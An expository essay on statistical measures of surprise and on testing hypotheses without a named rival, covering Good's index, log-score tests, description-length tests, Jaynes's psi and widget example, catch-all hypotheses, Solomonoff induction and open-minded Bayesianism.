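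Weaver's surprise index depends on how an observer describes the outcome. Suppose a supposedly fair coin lands heads 70 times in 100 flips. The number of heads has an index of about 2,400, but the exact sequence of heads and tails has an index of 1, like every other sequence. The observer therefore has to choose a quantity before using the index to find which of its values are surprising.

The British statistician I. J. Good generalised the index in 1956. In one of his versions, which uses logarithms, the index is the surprisal of what happened minus the entropy, which is the average surprisal the hypothesis implies. Bunescu and Uduehi show the difference between surprisal and entropy with examples from language. At the start of a story almost any noun could come next, so both the surprisal of the actual noun and the entropy are high. In a joke headline about Elon Musk blasting a rocket "into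 landfill", readers strongly expected "space", so the surprisal is high and the entropy is low.

### The log-score test

Good's version can test a hypothesis without a rival. In a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, a character recommends it for checking whether all of one's hypotheses are "scoring lower than they promised to score". Higher scores mean lower surprisal, so the check is whether the total surprisal is higher than it should be if the hypothesis is true.

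Suppose the hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with probability 0.9. A head then has a surprisal of 0.152 bits and a tail has 3.32 bits. The expected surprisal is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.469 bits per flip, or 46.9 bits for 100 flips. Each tail in place of a head adds 3.17 bits, and the number of tails has a standard deviation of 3, so the total surprisal has a standard deviation of 9.5 bits. If the coin lands heads only 80 times, the total is 80 × 0.152 + 20 × 3.32 = 78.6 bits, which is 31.7 bits, or 3.3 standard deviations, above the expected total. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of a total at least this high is about 0.002.

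In this example the test is equivalent to counting heads, since 80 is also 3.3 standard deviations below 90. The test is more useful when the predictions change from one observation to the next. A weather forecaster may give a 20 per cent chance of rain today and 70 per cent tomorrow, so a count of rainy days will not show whether the forecasts were good. But we can still add up the surprisals and compare the total with the sum of the average surprisals the forecasts imply.

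A person can test a set of hypotheses by testing every member and rejecting the set only if all of them fail. If one member is true, the person rejects the set by mistake only when that member fails, so the risk of a false alarm doesn't grow with the number of hypotheses. For example, if the set contains only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, both hypotheses imply an average surprisal of 81.1 bits for 100 flips, with a standard deviation of 6.9. A run with 50 heads has a surprisal of 120.8 bits under both, which is 5.8 standard deviations above the average, though the posterior stays at even odds.

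An excess in bits means little unless it is compared with the standard deviation. An excess of 31.7 bits is large for 100 flips, but for 10,000 flips of the same coin it is only a third of a standard deviation. Good noticed that his index passes any fixed threshold more easily as the data grow, and in 1988 he recommended using the tail probability instead, which is the total probability of all outcomes no more probable than the one that occurred.

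That measure has its own flaw. If a die has a thousand faces with slightly different probabilities, ranging from 0.00099 to 0.00101, the least probable face has a tail probability of only about 0.001, although it is almost as probable as any other. Bunescu and Uduehi describe a measure proposed by Howard in 2009 that avoids this. For each possible outcome, it takes the smaller of that outcome's probability and the observed outcome's probability, then adds up the results and subtracts the sum from 1. The least probable face of the die then gets about 0.01, on a scale where values near 1 are surprising.

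### Scores that are too good

A coin with a supposed 0.9 chance of heads could also land heads 100 times out of 100. This is the single most probable run under the hypothesis. It costs 15.2 bits, which is 31.7 bits fewer than average. Yet a perfect run has a probability of only about one in 38,000, so it is much stronger evidence of a mistake than 80 heads, which lies equally far from the average on the other side. (The distribution is lopsided, which is why a tail probability calculated exactly is safer than a count of standard deviations.)

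The coin may be more biased than the hypothesis says. Somebody may have altered the record to fit expectations, as Fisher suspected of Mendel's pea counts. If each flip tends to repeat the one before, unusually good and unusually bad scores both become more common.

A surprisingly good score does not show that a hypothesis is even nearly right. Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.9 on every flip. If the coin always lands heads, the forecaster loses 0.152 bits per flip more than someone who used the true chance, yet scores better than the 0.9 hypothesis predicts. If the true chance is 0.8, the excess loss is only 0.064 bits per flip on average, but the expected score is worse than the hypothesis predicts.

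### Runs that all cost the same

The hypothesis that a coin is fair passes the log-score test whatever the data. Each flip has a log score of one bit whichever way it lands, so every run of 100 flips scores 100 bits, with a standard deviation of zero. The hypothesis passes even if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails or lands heads every time. No run counts against it on the other measures either, since for every run the surprise index is 1, Good's difference is 0, the tail probability is 1 and Howard's measure is 0.

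The same problem arises to a lesser degree with unfair coins. If a coin lands tails on exactly every tenth flip, the hypothesis of a 0.9 chance of heads gets the expected score. If the hypothesis set contains every possible bias, as it did for the observer of the alternating coin, the hypothesis whose bias equals the observed share of heads always passes, because its total surprisal exactly equals its expected value.

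*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) collects 18 mathematical definitions of surprise from psychology and neuroscience. In one of its four categories, surprise is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. That measure doesn't reveal the alternation either, because the order of the flips doesn't affect the posterior when every hypothesis treats them as independent.

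People do notice an alternating coin, and some of this research suggests why. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe a model by Meyniel and others in which people watching a sequence estimate how often one item follows another, even when the experimenter has made the items independent. This assumption helps explain many experimental findings. Someone who thinks this way has alternation among their hypotheses from the start, so they don't need a special test to find it.

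Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, reject the idea that an event is surprising because it is improbable, or because it is less probable than other events. They must be right about the fair coin. All runs of the same length are equally probable, so something other than its probability must make HTHT… suspicious.

### Counting the short descriptions

An observer who suspects a particular kind of pattern can choose a test statistic before the coin is flipped. For alternation, the obvious one is the number of switches between heads and tails. In 100 fair flips there are 99 chances to switch, so the mean number of switches is 49.5, with a standard deviation of about 5. All runs are equally probable, but about 16 per cent of them have 49 or 50 switches, while only two have 99, one starting with heads and the other with tails. The probability of 99 switches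 is therefore 2^−99.

No one can choose a statistic for every pattern in advance. A more general method is to fix a language for describing runs, and to count a run against the fair-coin hypothesis if its description is much shorter than the run itself. This works because short descriptions are scarce. Suppose descriptions are strings of bits, and the run has n flips. There is one description of length zero, there are two of length one, four of length two, and so on. The number shorter than n − c bits is

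1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1

Each description picks out at most one of the 2^n runs, so a fraction smaller than 2^−c of the runs have a description that saves more than c bits. If the coin is fair, the probability of getting such a run is below 2^−c, whatever language the descriptions use.

Suppose a language uses 8 bits per character, and a number followed by a pattern means that many repetitions of the pattern. "50HT" then describes the alternating run in 32 bits, a saving of 68 bits. Fewer than 2^−67 of all runs, or one in 10^20, can be described so briefly. This is weaker than the 2^−99 from counting switches because the language can also describe many other patterns, which the observer didn't have to name. The method also gives the right answer for short runs. "5HT" takes 24 bits, more than the ten bits needed to list the flips themselves, so ten alternating flips don't count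 against the hypothesis.

The same idea works for hypotheses other than a fair coin if the observer compares the length of the description with the surprisal. The language must be one in which no description is the beginning of another, which an end mark ensures. If the descriptions have lengths L₁, L₂, …, the numbers 2^−L₁, 2^−L₂, … then add up to at most one. If the hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a run whose description is at least c bits shorter than its surprisal is therefore at most 2^−c. For example, if the hypothesis is a 0.9 chance of heads, 1,000 flips with tails on every tenth flip have a surprisal of 469 bits. This run passes the log-score test, but "100HHHHHHHHHT" and an end mark describe it in 112 bits, and the probability of such a saving under the hypothesis is at most about 2^−357.

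The observer has to fix the language before seeing the data, because afterwards it is easy to invent one with a single letter for the run that occurred. In the 1960s, Andrei Kolmogorov and others proposed using a general-purpose programming language and measuring a run by the length of the shortest program that prints it. The lengths in any two such languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for a run of millions of flips, but for a run of 100 it can easily be larger than the saving from a shorter description.

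### A test that contains all the others

In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf found a way to combine all the patterns that a computer could check for. Roughly, each of his tests is a program that lists suspicious runs at levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. The list at level m may contain at most a fraction 2^−m of all the runs of any given length. Counting switches and looking for the digits of pi are both tests of this kind.

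We can number all these tests and merge them into one. The merged test lists a run at level m if test number 1 lists it at level m + 1, or test number 2 lists it at level m + 2, and so on. The fractions add up to at most 2^−(m+1) + 2^−(m+2) + … = 2^−m, so the merged test obeys the same limit as the others. If test number 20 lists a run at level 50, the merged test lists it at level 30. Any run that badly fails some test therefore fails the merged test too, at a level lower by at most that test's number. Martin-Löf called the merged test a universal test. Apart from a constant, it gives the number of bits the shortest program saves.

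No program can carry out the universal test completely. Suppose a program could decide whether any given run is on the list at level 1. That list contains at most half the runs of each length, so for each length the program could find the alphabetically first run that isn't on it. Only one run of each length has this property, and a computer could check for it, so this check would be one of the numbered tests. The universal test would then have to list that run if it is long enough, which contradicts the run not being on the list.

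A program can list suspicious runs indefinitely, so any suspicious run will eventually appear on the list. The program can never confirm that a run is free of patterns, because the run might appear later. Ordinary file compression has the same limit in practice. If a compressor shortens a record of coin flips by 50 bits, that is good evidence against a fair coin. But ordinary compressors can't shorten the binary digits of pi, although a short program can print them.

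### Patterns noticed afterwards

People usually notice a pattern before they ask how probable it was. The lecture slides *How a (radical) Subjectivist can revise a statistical model* point out one suspicious pattern in a run of 20 zeros and ones and leave the reader to find others. Others are easy to find. The run ends in 010101, and near the start it has three ones, four zeros and three ones. If the digits are like fair coin flips, the last six alternate with a probability of only 1/32. But a reader would have been just as struck by six alternating digits anywhere else in the run, and the chance of finding them somewhere is about 24 per cent.

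The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, is to multiply the probability of the pattern by the number of patterns that the observer might have noticed. A stretch of six digits can begin in 15 places, so the corrected figure is 15/32, or 47 per cent. This is higher than the true 24 per cent because stretches often overlap, so the correction is cautious. A strictly alternating run of 100 flips remains very improbable after the correction, with a corrected figure below 10^−23 even if the observer would have noticed a million other equally improbable patterns.

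A Bayesian can apply the same penalty through the prior. Suppose someone assigns a probability of one in a million to a coin following some simple repeating pattern, and divides it equally among a thousand patterns. Strict alternation starting with heads then has a prior of 10^−9. Each flip that fits the pattern doubles its odds relative to a fair coin. Those odds are still below one in ten million after six alternating flips, about even after 30, and about 10^21 to one after 100.

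Both corrections depend on how many patterns the observer would have listed beforehand. The observer didn't write such a list, so somebody has to guess its length, and the guess can decide the result. *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* reports that different analyses of the data from a single medical trial gave tail probabilities of 0.001, 0.051, 0.083, 0.28 and 0.62. The essay uses this to argue that we should stop counting results that could have happened but didn't, and use only the probability of the actual data. That works for comparing one hypothesis with another. But a fair coin gives every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, 2^−100, so that probability alone can't count against the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

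A better remedy, where the data allow it, is to look for patterns in one part and test them on another. If somebody sees that the first 50 flips alternate and predicts that the next 50 will too, a fair coin has a 2^−50 chance of matching the prediction. That probability is the same however many patterns the person tried on the first 50 flips.

### The sure-thing hypothesis

The likelihoodist's rigged coin, which was bound to produce exactly the observed sequence, is what the American physicist Edwin Jaynes called the "sure-thing" hypothesis in his textbook *Probability Theory*. In *Hypothesis testing without Alternatives*, a commentary on Jaynes's treatment of significance tests, Schiffels (2017) would give this hypothesis a prior probability of zero.

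Jaynes argued that before anybody saw the data there were many sure-thing hypotheses, each giving one possible result probability 1, and that they have to share whatever prior the idea deserves. For 100 flips there are 2^100 of them. If they share equally, the one that turns out to fit gains a factor of 2^100 over the fair coin, which exactly offsets its 2^−100 share of the prior. The probability that somebody rigged the coin to give a predetermined run is then the same after the flips as before. To learn from the flips whether the coin was rigged, a person has to give some runs, such as those with short descriptions, a larger share than others.

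Jaynes also wanted to know how much better a reasonable rival could do. Let an experiment have several possible outcomes, numbered by k. The hypothesis gives outcome k the probability pₖ, and it occurs nₖ times in n trials. Jaynes's measure, called psi, is

ψ = 10 × [ n₁ log₁₀( n₁ / (n p₁) ) + n₂ log₁₀( n₂ / (n p₂) ) + … ]

The quantity ψ compares the hypothesis under test with the best-fitting member of what Jaynes called the Bernoulli class, which contains all hypotheses with independent trials and fixed probabilities. It is measured in decibels, and every ten decibels multiply the odds by ten. The best-fitting member has probabilities equal to the observed frequencies. No hypothesis in the class can gain more than ψ decibels on the one under test.

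If a supposedly fair coin lands heads 70 times in 100, psi is 35.7 decibels, which means the data can favour a rival bias over fairness by a factor of at most about 3,700. Somebody whose prior odds in favour of fairness were 10,000 to one can therefore still think the coin is probably fair, without considering any particular bias. The actual factor is usually smaller. If the rival is a bias that could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal credibility, the 70 heads favour it by a factor of only about 430.

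How much we can learn from psi depends on the class of rival hypotheses. The table shows the maximum number of bits that a rival in each class can gain over the fair-coin hypothesis, both for the alternating run and for an ordinary-looking run with 50 heads and 50 switches.

| Rivals allowed | Alternating run | Ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips with any bias | 0 | 0 |
| Each flip differs from the last with some fixed probability | 99 | 0.01 |
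| Any hypothesis at all | 100 | 100 |

In the first class, no hypothesis fits the data better than the fair coin, so an observer who looks only there will never suspect the alternating coin. In the last class, the sure-thing hypothesis always gains 100 bits, so a large gain is uninformative. An observer can tell the two runs apart only by using the middle class.

Schiffels turns psi into a posterior probability by giving the hypothesis and its best rival even prior odds. For 55 heads in 100 flips, the probability that the coin is fair is then 0.38, close to the conventional tail probability of 0.37. The agreement is a coincidence, since for 60 heads the probability of fairness is 0.12 and the tail probability is 0.06. Schiffels's result is the lowest the probability of fairness could fall, from even odds, against any mixture of biases. It isn't really a posterior, because nobody could have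 given a prior of one half to a rival chosen after the flips.

Jaynes's main example, which Schiffels retells, is a coin that can also land on its edge. In 29 tosses there are 14 heads, 14 tails and one edge. Ms A, who knows coins, had given the three outcomes probabilities of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. Mr B, who lives on Mars and has never seen a coin, had given each of them 1/3. Psi is 8.3 decibels for A's hypothesis and 35.2 for B's. The best rival fits seven times better than A's hypothesis and 3,300 times better than B's. (Schiffels gets gaps about half as large, apparently through a slip in calculating the best rival's likelihood.)

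The chi-squared test, one of the most common tests of fit, ranks A and B the other way round. It divides the squared difference between each observed and expected count by the expected count, and adds up the results. The total is 15.3 for A and 11.7 for B, giving tail probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.003. Almost all of A's total comes from the one edge, because the expected number of edges under A is 0.058 and the test divides by that number. Yet under A, an edge turns up in about one in 18 runs of 29 tosses. The chi-squared test is an approximation that works when all the expected counts are fairly large, so this example is a hard case for it, but psi correctly limits what a Bernoulli rival can gain whatever the expected counts are.

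Even an enormous psi doesn't support the rival hypothesis that achieves it. In *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of the same textbook, Jaynes considers a card-guessing experiment reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart was right 9,410 times in 37,100 guesses, whereas chance alone would give about 7,420, with a standard deviation of 77. Psi is about 1,360 decibels, so the data multiply the odds that she had a 25 per cent success rate, rather than guessing by pure chance, by 10^136.

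Jaynes did not believe in her telepathy. He could think of perhaps a hundred other explanations, such as errors in the records, a hidden mirror, unreported bad days and fraud, and he thought each was more probable than telepathy before the experiment. If they make the reported score about as probable as telepathy does, the experiment doesn't change the odds between them and telepathy. The score rules out pure chance but leaves telepathy less probable than any of them.

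## Can "none of the above" be treated as one more hypothesis?

Jaynes could doubt Mrs Stewart's telepathy because he had other explanations of her score in mind, such as fraud and errors in the records. Anyone who can name such alternatives can add them to the list of hypotheses and use Bayes' rule to update their probabilities like any others. Explanations that nobody has thought of are harder to include.

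### Fifty bad widgets

In *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of his textbook, Jaynes adapts an example from Good. Eleven machines make widgets. One in six widgets from each of the first ten machines is defective, and one in three from the eleventh. Someone picks an unlabelled box and tests widgets from it to find out whether it came from the eleventh machine. The prior odds are ten to one against, or −10 decibels. A defective widget is twice as probable if the box came from the eleventh machine, so it adds 3 decibels, and a good widget subtracts about 1. If five of the first twelve widgets are defective, the total is −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibels, and the probability that the box came from the eleventh machine is about 0.4.

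Now suppose the person tests fifty widgets and all of them are defective. The evidence for "one in three" rises by 150 decibels, to +140, which puts the probability of that hypothesis within about 10^−14 of one. Nobody would believe this, because a box with one defective widget in three yields fifty defective widgets in a row with a probability of about 10^−24. Anyone who saw this would conclude that something had gone wrong with the machine.

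Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, that 99 widgets in 100 are defective, and gives it a prior probability of one in a million. The table shows the posterior probabilities when every widget tested so far is defective.

| Widgets tested | One in six | One in three | 99 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 23.8% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 90.9% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 62.6% | 36.8% |
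| 11 | 0.2% | 36.4% | 63.5% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

At first the third hypothesis, "99 in 100", makes no visible difference, and "one in three" gains on "one in six" as before. The probability of "one in three" peaks at the seventh widget. From then on its main competitor is "99 in 100", which gains on it by a factor of 2.97 with every defective widget and overtakes it at the eleventh. After fifty defective widgets, the odds are about 5 × 10^18 to one in favor of "99 in 100", the broken machine.

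Jaynes compares the third hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which hangs unused until somebody needs it. In an ordinary test its probability stays far below those of the others and it has no effect on the conclusion, but very unexpected data can raise its probability enough to change the conclusion. Its exact prior hardly matters. With a prior of one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the third hypothesis would become the most probable at the 24th widget instead of the 11th.

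A reserve hypothesis protects only against the failure it describes. Suppose that 60 of the first 100 widgets are defective. A box with one defective widget in three would produce at least that many about four times in 100 million, so something is clearly wrong. But "99 in 100" fits even worse, because each good widget counts against it as heavily as almost four defective ones count for it. The posterior for "one in three" is again within 10^−13 of one. Jaynes calculates that the share of defective widgets has to stay above 79 per cent for "99 in 100" to win in the end.

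In an exercise, he asks about a box in which a quarter of the widgets are defective, a fraction between those of the two kinds of machine. If the reserve hypothesis is "one in four", with the same prior of one in a million, it takes about 700 widgets to become more probable than the other two together. This seems right, since such a small discrepancy takes far more data to notice than a box full of bad widgets.

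Throughout the book, Jaynes imagines a robot that reasons by the rules of probability. He compares the robot in the fifty-widget test to a small child who believes whatever adults say. He writes that the robot could be made suspicious automatically, but for most problems he prefers the gullible one because its users control it better. An automatically sceptical robot might refuse to believe something startling but true. Users of the gullible robot therefore have to anticipate when it will need a reserve hypothesis and supply one.

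### The prophet's letters

A well-known swindle depends on its victims missing a hypothesis. Skepsis' *Letters from a clairvoyant* retells the mathematician John Allen Paulos's version. An adviser writes to 32,000 people and tells half of them that a share price will rise and half that it will fall. He then writes again only to the 16,000 who got the right forecast, and so on. After six rounds, 500 people have received six correct forecasts, and he asks each of them for $500 for a seventh. If they all pay, he earns $250,000. According to Gizmodo's *The Best “Psychic” Scam of All Time*, a 1957 episode of *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* used the same plot.

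Suppose a recipient considers only two hypotheses, that the adviser is guessing and that he can foresee prices. A guesser gets all six forecasts right with probability 1/64, so the letters favour foresight by 64 to one. The comparison changes when the recipient adds selective mailing as a third hypothesis. Everybody who gets the request for money has seen six correct forecasts, whether the adviser is a fraud or a prophet. If a fraud and a prophet would each send the request to 500 people, the perfect record favours neither of them, and the recipient is left with the prior odds, which heavily favour fraud.

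A real prophet might instead keep writing to all 32,000. Anyone on the original mailing list would then be certain to get the request if the sender were a prophet, but would have only a 1/64 chance of getting it if the sender were a fraud, so foresight would keep its advantage. But a recipient who thinks fraud is 100,000 times as common as foresight should still favour fraud by more than 1,500 to one. On these assumptions, it would take 17 correct forecasts to make foresight the more probable explanation. A fraud who wanted 500 people to see 17 in a row would have to start with more than 65 million letters.

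The participants in an online discussion, *Is Bayesianism susceptible to the mail order prophet scam*, mostly gave this kind of answer. They said a sensible person knows that such letters are nearly always a scam, so six of them change little. The person who asked the question replied that all the answers assumed a recipient with good priors who already knew about scams, while people at the frontier of knowledge have neither advantage. This is a fair objection, since the recipient is safe only because somebody has already thought of selective mailing.

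### What "something else" predicts

To make room for unknown explanations, the American philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that people divide their belief among the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed and keep some for the catch-all hypothesis that none of these is true. If somebody later proposes a new hypothesis, its probability comes out of the catch-all's share. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) describe the history of this proposal in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*.

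Suppose there are two known hypotheses, h₁ and h₂, and write c for the catch-all. The denominator in Bayes' rule is then

P(D) = P(h₁) × P(D | h₁) + P(h₂) × P(D | h₂) + P(c) × P(D | c)

A person can choose P(c) by asking how often lists of hypotheses like theirs turn out to be wrong. It is much harder to choose P(D | c), the probability of the data if something else is going on, because nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts.

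The choice can decide the result. Suppose the known hypotheses are that a coin's chance of heads is 1/4 and that it is 3/4, and the catch-all has a prior of one in a thousand. The coin then lands heads 100 times in a row. Here are two ways to fill in P(D | c):

- If "something else" means that every sequence is equally probable, the run has a likelihood of 2^−100. This is so much lower than its likelihood under the 3/4 hypothesis that the probability of the catch-all falls to about 5 × 10^−21.
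- If "something else" means that the chance of heads could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally credible, the run has a likelihood of 1/101. The odds are then about 60 million to one in favour of the catch-all.

The first version of the catch-all is really the hypothesis that the coin is fair, so the person becomes certain that the list is right even as the flips show that it is wrong. The second is the hypothesis that the flips are independent and the bias is unknown, and it would fail if the coin alternated between heads and tails. Giving the catch-all a definite likelihood turns it into one more specific hypothesis, and some other hypothesis may still be true.

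Giving the catch-all a very small prior and then ignoring it can go badly wrong, as Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. They imagine an urn of 10^15 balls, filled according to one of 26 theories, named A to Z. Under theory A, all the balls but one are labeled "A" and the last is labeled "Z". Theories B to Y follow the same pattern with their own letters. Under theory Z, every ball is labeled "Z". The prior of theory A is about 1/2, that of B is about 1/4, and so on down to about 1.5 × 10^−8 for theory Z.

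Somebody draws a ball with the label "Z". If they had left out theories X, Y and Z, whose combined prior is about one in ten million, they would calculate that theory A still has a probability of one half. All the theories they kept make the draw equally improbable, so the draw doesn't affect the odds between them. With theory Z included, the probability of A falls to about 3 × 10^−8. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 × 10^−7, apparently a slip.)

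In their other example, a person is 99.9999 per cent sure that the Earth is roughly a sphere, but every photograph from space shows a body with four corners. Nobody has ever taken the tetrahedron theory seriously, and its prior is one in ten million. The sphere keeps a probability of 0.99999 if the person leaves the tetrahedron out of the set of hypotheses, but falls to about one in a thousand if they include it.

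Fitelson and Thomason say that people may ignore very improbable theories only if at least one of the theories they do consider makes the data reasonably probable, or if none of the ignored theories does. They suspect that in the history of science often neither condition held.

When there are many observations, even a true hypothesis makes the exact data extremely improbable. The first condition therefore has to apply to some feature of the data, such as the number of heads, and we have to choose that feature well.

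### Odds within the list

Many statisticians avoid the problem by never giving the catch-all a number. They report only the odds between the hypotheses they have, where P(D) cancels out. A posterior of 0.99 then means "0.99 if one of the listed hypotheses is true". Sterkenburg and de Heide think this matches statistical practice, in which people adopt a model tentatively, without committing to its truth.

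The person who tested fifty widgets can defend the odds of 10^14 to one as correct between "one in three" and "one in six". But probabilities conditional on the list never show when to stop relying on it. They are also not enough for deciding whether to believe a theory at all. A physicist wondering whether to spend ten years on a theory wants to know how probable it is, not just its odds against one rival.

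### Estimating the unknown rivals

Dawid and Wells (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*, tried to assign numbers to rival hypotheses that nobody has conceived. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that each known elementary particle has a partner with a different spin. In the low-energy version, the partners are light enough that many physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, to produce them. The LHC has found none so far.

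One argument for supersymmetry is that, if it is true, the measured strengths of three of the forces of nature come very close to a single value when extrapolated to very high energies. We would expect this if the three forces are really one, as grand unified theories propose. Dawid and Wells estimate that if neither idea were true, the probability of the strengths coming this close would be about one in a thousand. The observation therefore seems to favour supersymmetry with grand unification by 1,000 to one.

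But some unknown theory may also explain it. Dawid and Wells define a hypothesis U as "there is a viable theory, neither supersymmetry nor grand unification, that explains this observation". Its likelihood is one by definition, which solves the problem of the catch-all's predictions. Only its prior, u, is left to choose, and the probability of the observation without supersymmetry or grand unification becomes

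0.001 × (1 − u) + 1 × u

This is 0.001 if u is zero but about 0.101 if u is 0.1, in which case the observation favours supersymmetry with grand unification by only ten to one. The strength of the evidence then depends almost entirely on how likely people think it is that they have missed something.

The model has five terms of this kind, for different observations. Dawid and Wells combine them with four basic theories (with or without supersymmetry, and with or without grand unification), which makes 128 hypotheses. They then calculate results for several imaginary physicists. One is an optimist, who thinks that researchers have probably found most of the promising approaches to a problem they have worked on for a long time. Another is a pessimist, who thinks the right explanation may well be one that nobody has conceived.

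The LHC results moderately lower the probability of supersymmetry for optimists, though it stays substantial, and hardly change it for pessimists. One reason the drop is only moderate is that Dawid and Wells consider it as likely as not, before the evidence, that supersymmetry takes a form the LHC would not have detected. If supersymmetry is true, the failure to find it therefore has a probability of one half, so it can at most halve the odds. Someone who was 80 per cent sure would still be 67 per cent sure afterwards. Many physicists have lost more confidence than that, and a physicist who thought the undetectable forms less probable would have to.

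The estimates are rough, but they let two physicists who disagree about supersymmetry find out whether they differ about the physics or about how often physicists overlook the right theory. Defining an unknown theory by the observation it explains has a weakness. Like the sure-thing hypothesis, such a theory fits by construction, so only a low prior can count against it. The only evidence about that prior is the field's track record, which doesn't fix a precise number.

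### Every hypothesis that a computer could check

Another answer is to make the list of hypotheses so broad that it needs no catch-all. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a form of Bayesian inference that includes every hypothesis a computer program can express. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the method for readers outside the field and defend it as the gold standard for inductive reasoning. They see it as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

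The prior of each hypothesis depends on the length of its shortest program, on the same principle as the short descriptions of coin flips. If the shortest program has k bits, the prior is about 2^−k. A reasoner's total surprisal can exceed that of any hypothesis on the list by at most the surprisal of that hypothesis's prior, so not knowing the hypothesis from the start adds at most about k bits. Suppose a 200-bit program can express the rule that heads and tails alternate. Over 10,000 flips of an alternating coin, Solomonoff's reasoner has a total surprisal of at most about 200 bits, while an observer who allows only independent flips has one of about 10,000.

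No program can carry out this method exactly. In fact, no reasoner whose forecasts a program can calculate has every computable hypothesis on its list. The proof, which goes back to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam, is short:

1. Suppose that some program calculates the reasoner's probability of heads on the next flip, for any record of earlier flips.
2. Write a second program that runs the first and always outputs the side to which the reasoner gives the lower probability (or heads if they are equal).
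3. The second program produces a definite sequence, so "the coin follows this sequence" is a computable hypothesis. Suppose that it is on the reasoner's list, with prior w.
4. The reasoner gives each flip in the sequence a probability of at most one half, so it gives the first n flips a probability of at most 2^−n.
5. But the reasoner must give them a probability of at least w, because one hypothesis on its list has prior w and makes them certain.

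Once n is large enough, 2^−n is smaller than w, which is a contradiction. If w is 2^−100, for example, the contradiction appears at the 101st flip. So the reasoner must have left the hypothesis out. The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's method, because no program can calculate that method's forecasts.

Rathmanner and Hutter discuss several practical approximations of Solomonoff's method, such as context tree weighting, which averages over many models that predict the next symbol from the last few. By the same proof, any computable approximation omits some computable hypothesis, so its user needs a catch-all again. The omission may do little harm in practice if the approximation covers enough hypotheses. The choice of programming language also affects the priors, which matters most when there are few data.

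### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

If no usable list is complete, people need rules for extending it. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn, two philosophers of science, developed Shimony's idea into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. Sterkenburg and de Heide describe its three main versions:

- In the vocal version, the catch-all has a prior and a likelihood, but both are only symbols. The reasoner carries them through every calculation, and so never gets an actual number for the probability of a hypothesis.
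- In the silent version, the reasoner uses only probabilities conditional on the current list. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, the reasoner simply chooses its posterior and scales the others down, which leaves the odds between them unchanged.
- In the hybrid version, the reasoner works silently until somebody proposes a new hypothesis. It then takes a prior for the newcomer out of the catch-all's share and recalculates everything from the first observation.

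The versions differ in how they treat old evidence, meaning data known before anyone thought of the hypothesis. Suppose that a tester has only "one in six" and "one in three" on the list, and after twenty defective widgets a colleague suggests that the machine is broken. Under the hybrid version, the tester gives "99 in 100" a prior of one in a million and applies all twenty widgets to it, as though it had been on the list from the start. It then leads "one in three" by about 30,000 to one. Some philosophers object that this counts the data twice, because the twenty widgets prompted the suggestion and may have influenced its prior.

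Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded reasoner still converges to the truth. A standard Bayesian whose fixed list includes the true hypothesis is almost certain to end up with the right forecasts. An open-minded reasoner has the same guarantee once somebody proposes the true hypothesis, provided that new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If they can keep arriving forever, none of the three versions of open-minded reasoning guarantees convergence.

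The silent version fails easily. Suppose the list includes the true hypothesis, that a coin lands heads nine times in ten. From time to time, somebody proposes that the next flip is certain to be tails, and the reasoner gives this new hypothesis a posterior of 0.2. The flip usually refutes the proposal, but another soon follows. Each time, the reasoner's probability of tails is above 0.2, although the true probability is 0.1, so its forecasts never settle.

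Sterkenburg and de Heide found an example in which the hybrid version fails to protect the true hypothesis, even though the catch-all has only a limited share to give away. A coin is fair, and "fair" is on the list. Someone repeatedly looks at the past flips and proposes a new hypothesis that gives each of those outcomes a probability of one, puts 0.9 on one side for the next flip, and gives each side 0.5 after that. The first such hypothesis gets half of the catch-all's share, the second gets a quarter, and so on, so the share never runs out.

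Suppose the catch-all's share was 1 per cent and 19 flips have passed since the ninth proposal. The tenth proposal then has a prior of about one in 100,000. Those 19 flips cut the likelihood of the fair-coin hypothesis by a factor of 2^19, or about 520,000. They cut the ninth proposal's likelihood by a factor of about 290,000 even if its forecast for the first of them came true, and they leave the new proposal's likelihood unchanged. The new proposal's posterior is therefore above 0.7, and the reasoner puts more than 0.6 on one side of a fair coin. Each later proposal needs a gap one flip longer than the one before. As long as the gaps keep growing, the forecasts go wrong forever.

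These proposals are sure-thing hypotheses about the past flips. Jaynes required the prior to be split between all such hypotheses, but the reasoner considers only the one that somebody wrote down after seeing the flips, so a hypothesis that fits perfectly gets far too much prior probability.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair this by changing how the reasoner treats old evidence. When a new hypothesis arrives, the reasoner treats it as if it had given the past data the same probability that the reasoner did. The past data then count neither for nor against the new hypothesis, so its posterior on arrival is the share of probability it receives. Together with the limit on the catch-all's share, this restores the guarantee that if somebody proposes the true hypothesis at some point, the reasoner's forecasts for the next observation will, with probability one, converge to the true probabilities.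 Sterkenburg and de Heide suspect that the same holds for forecasts of the whole future, but they have not proved it.

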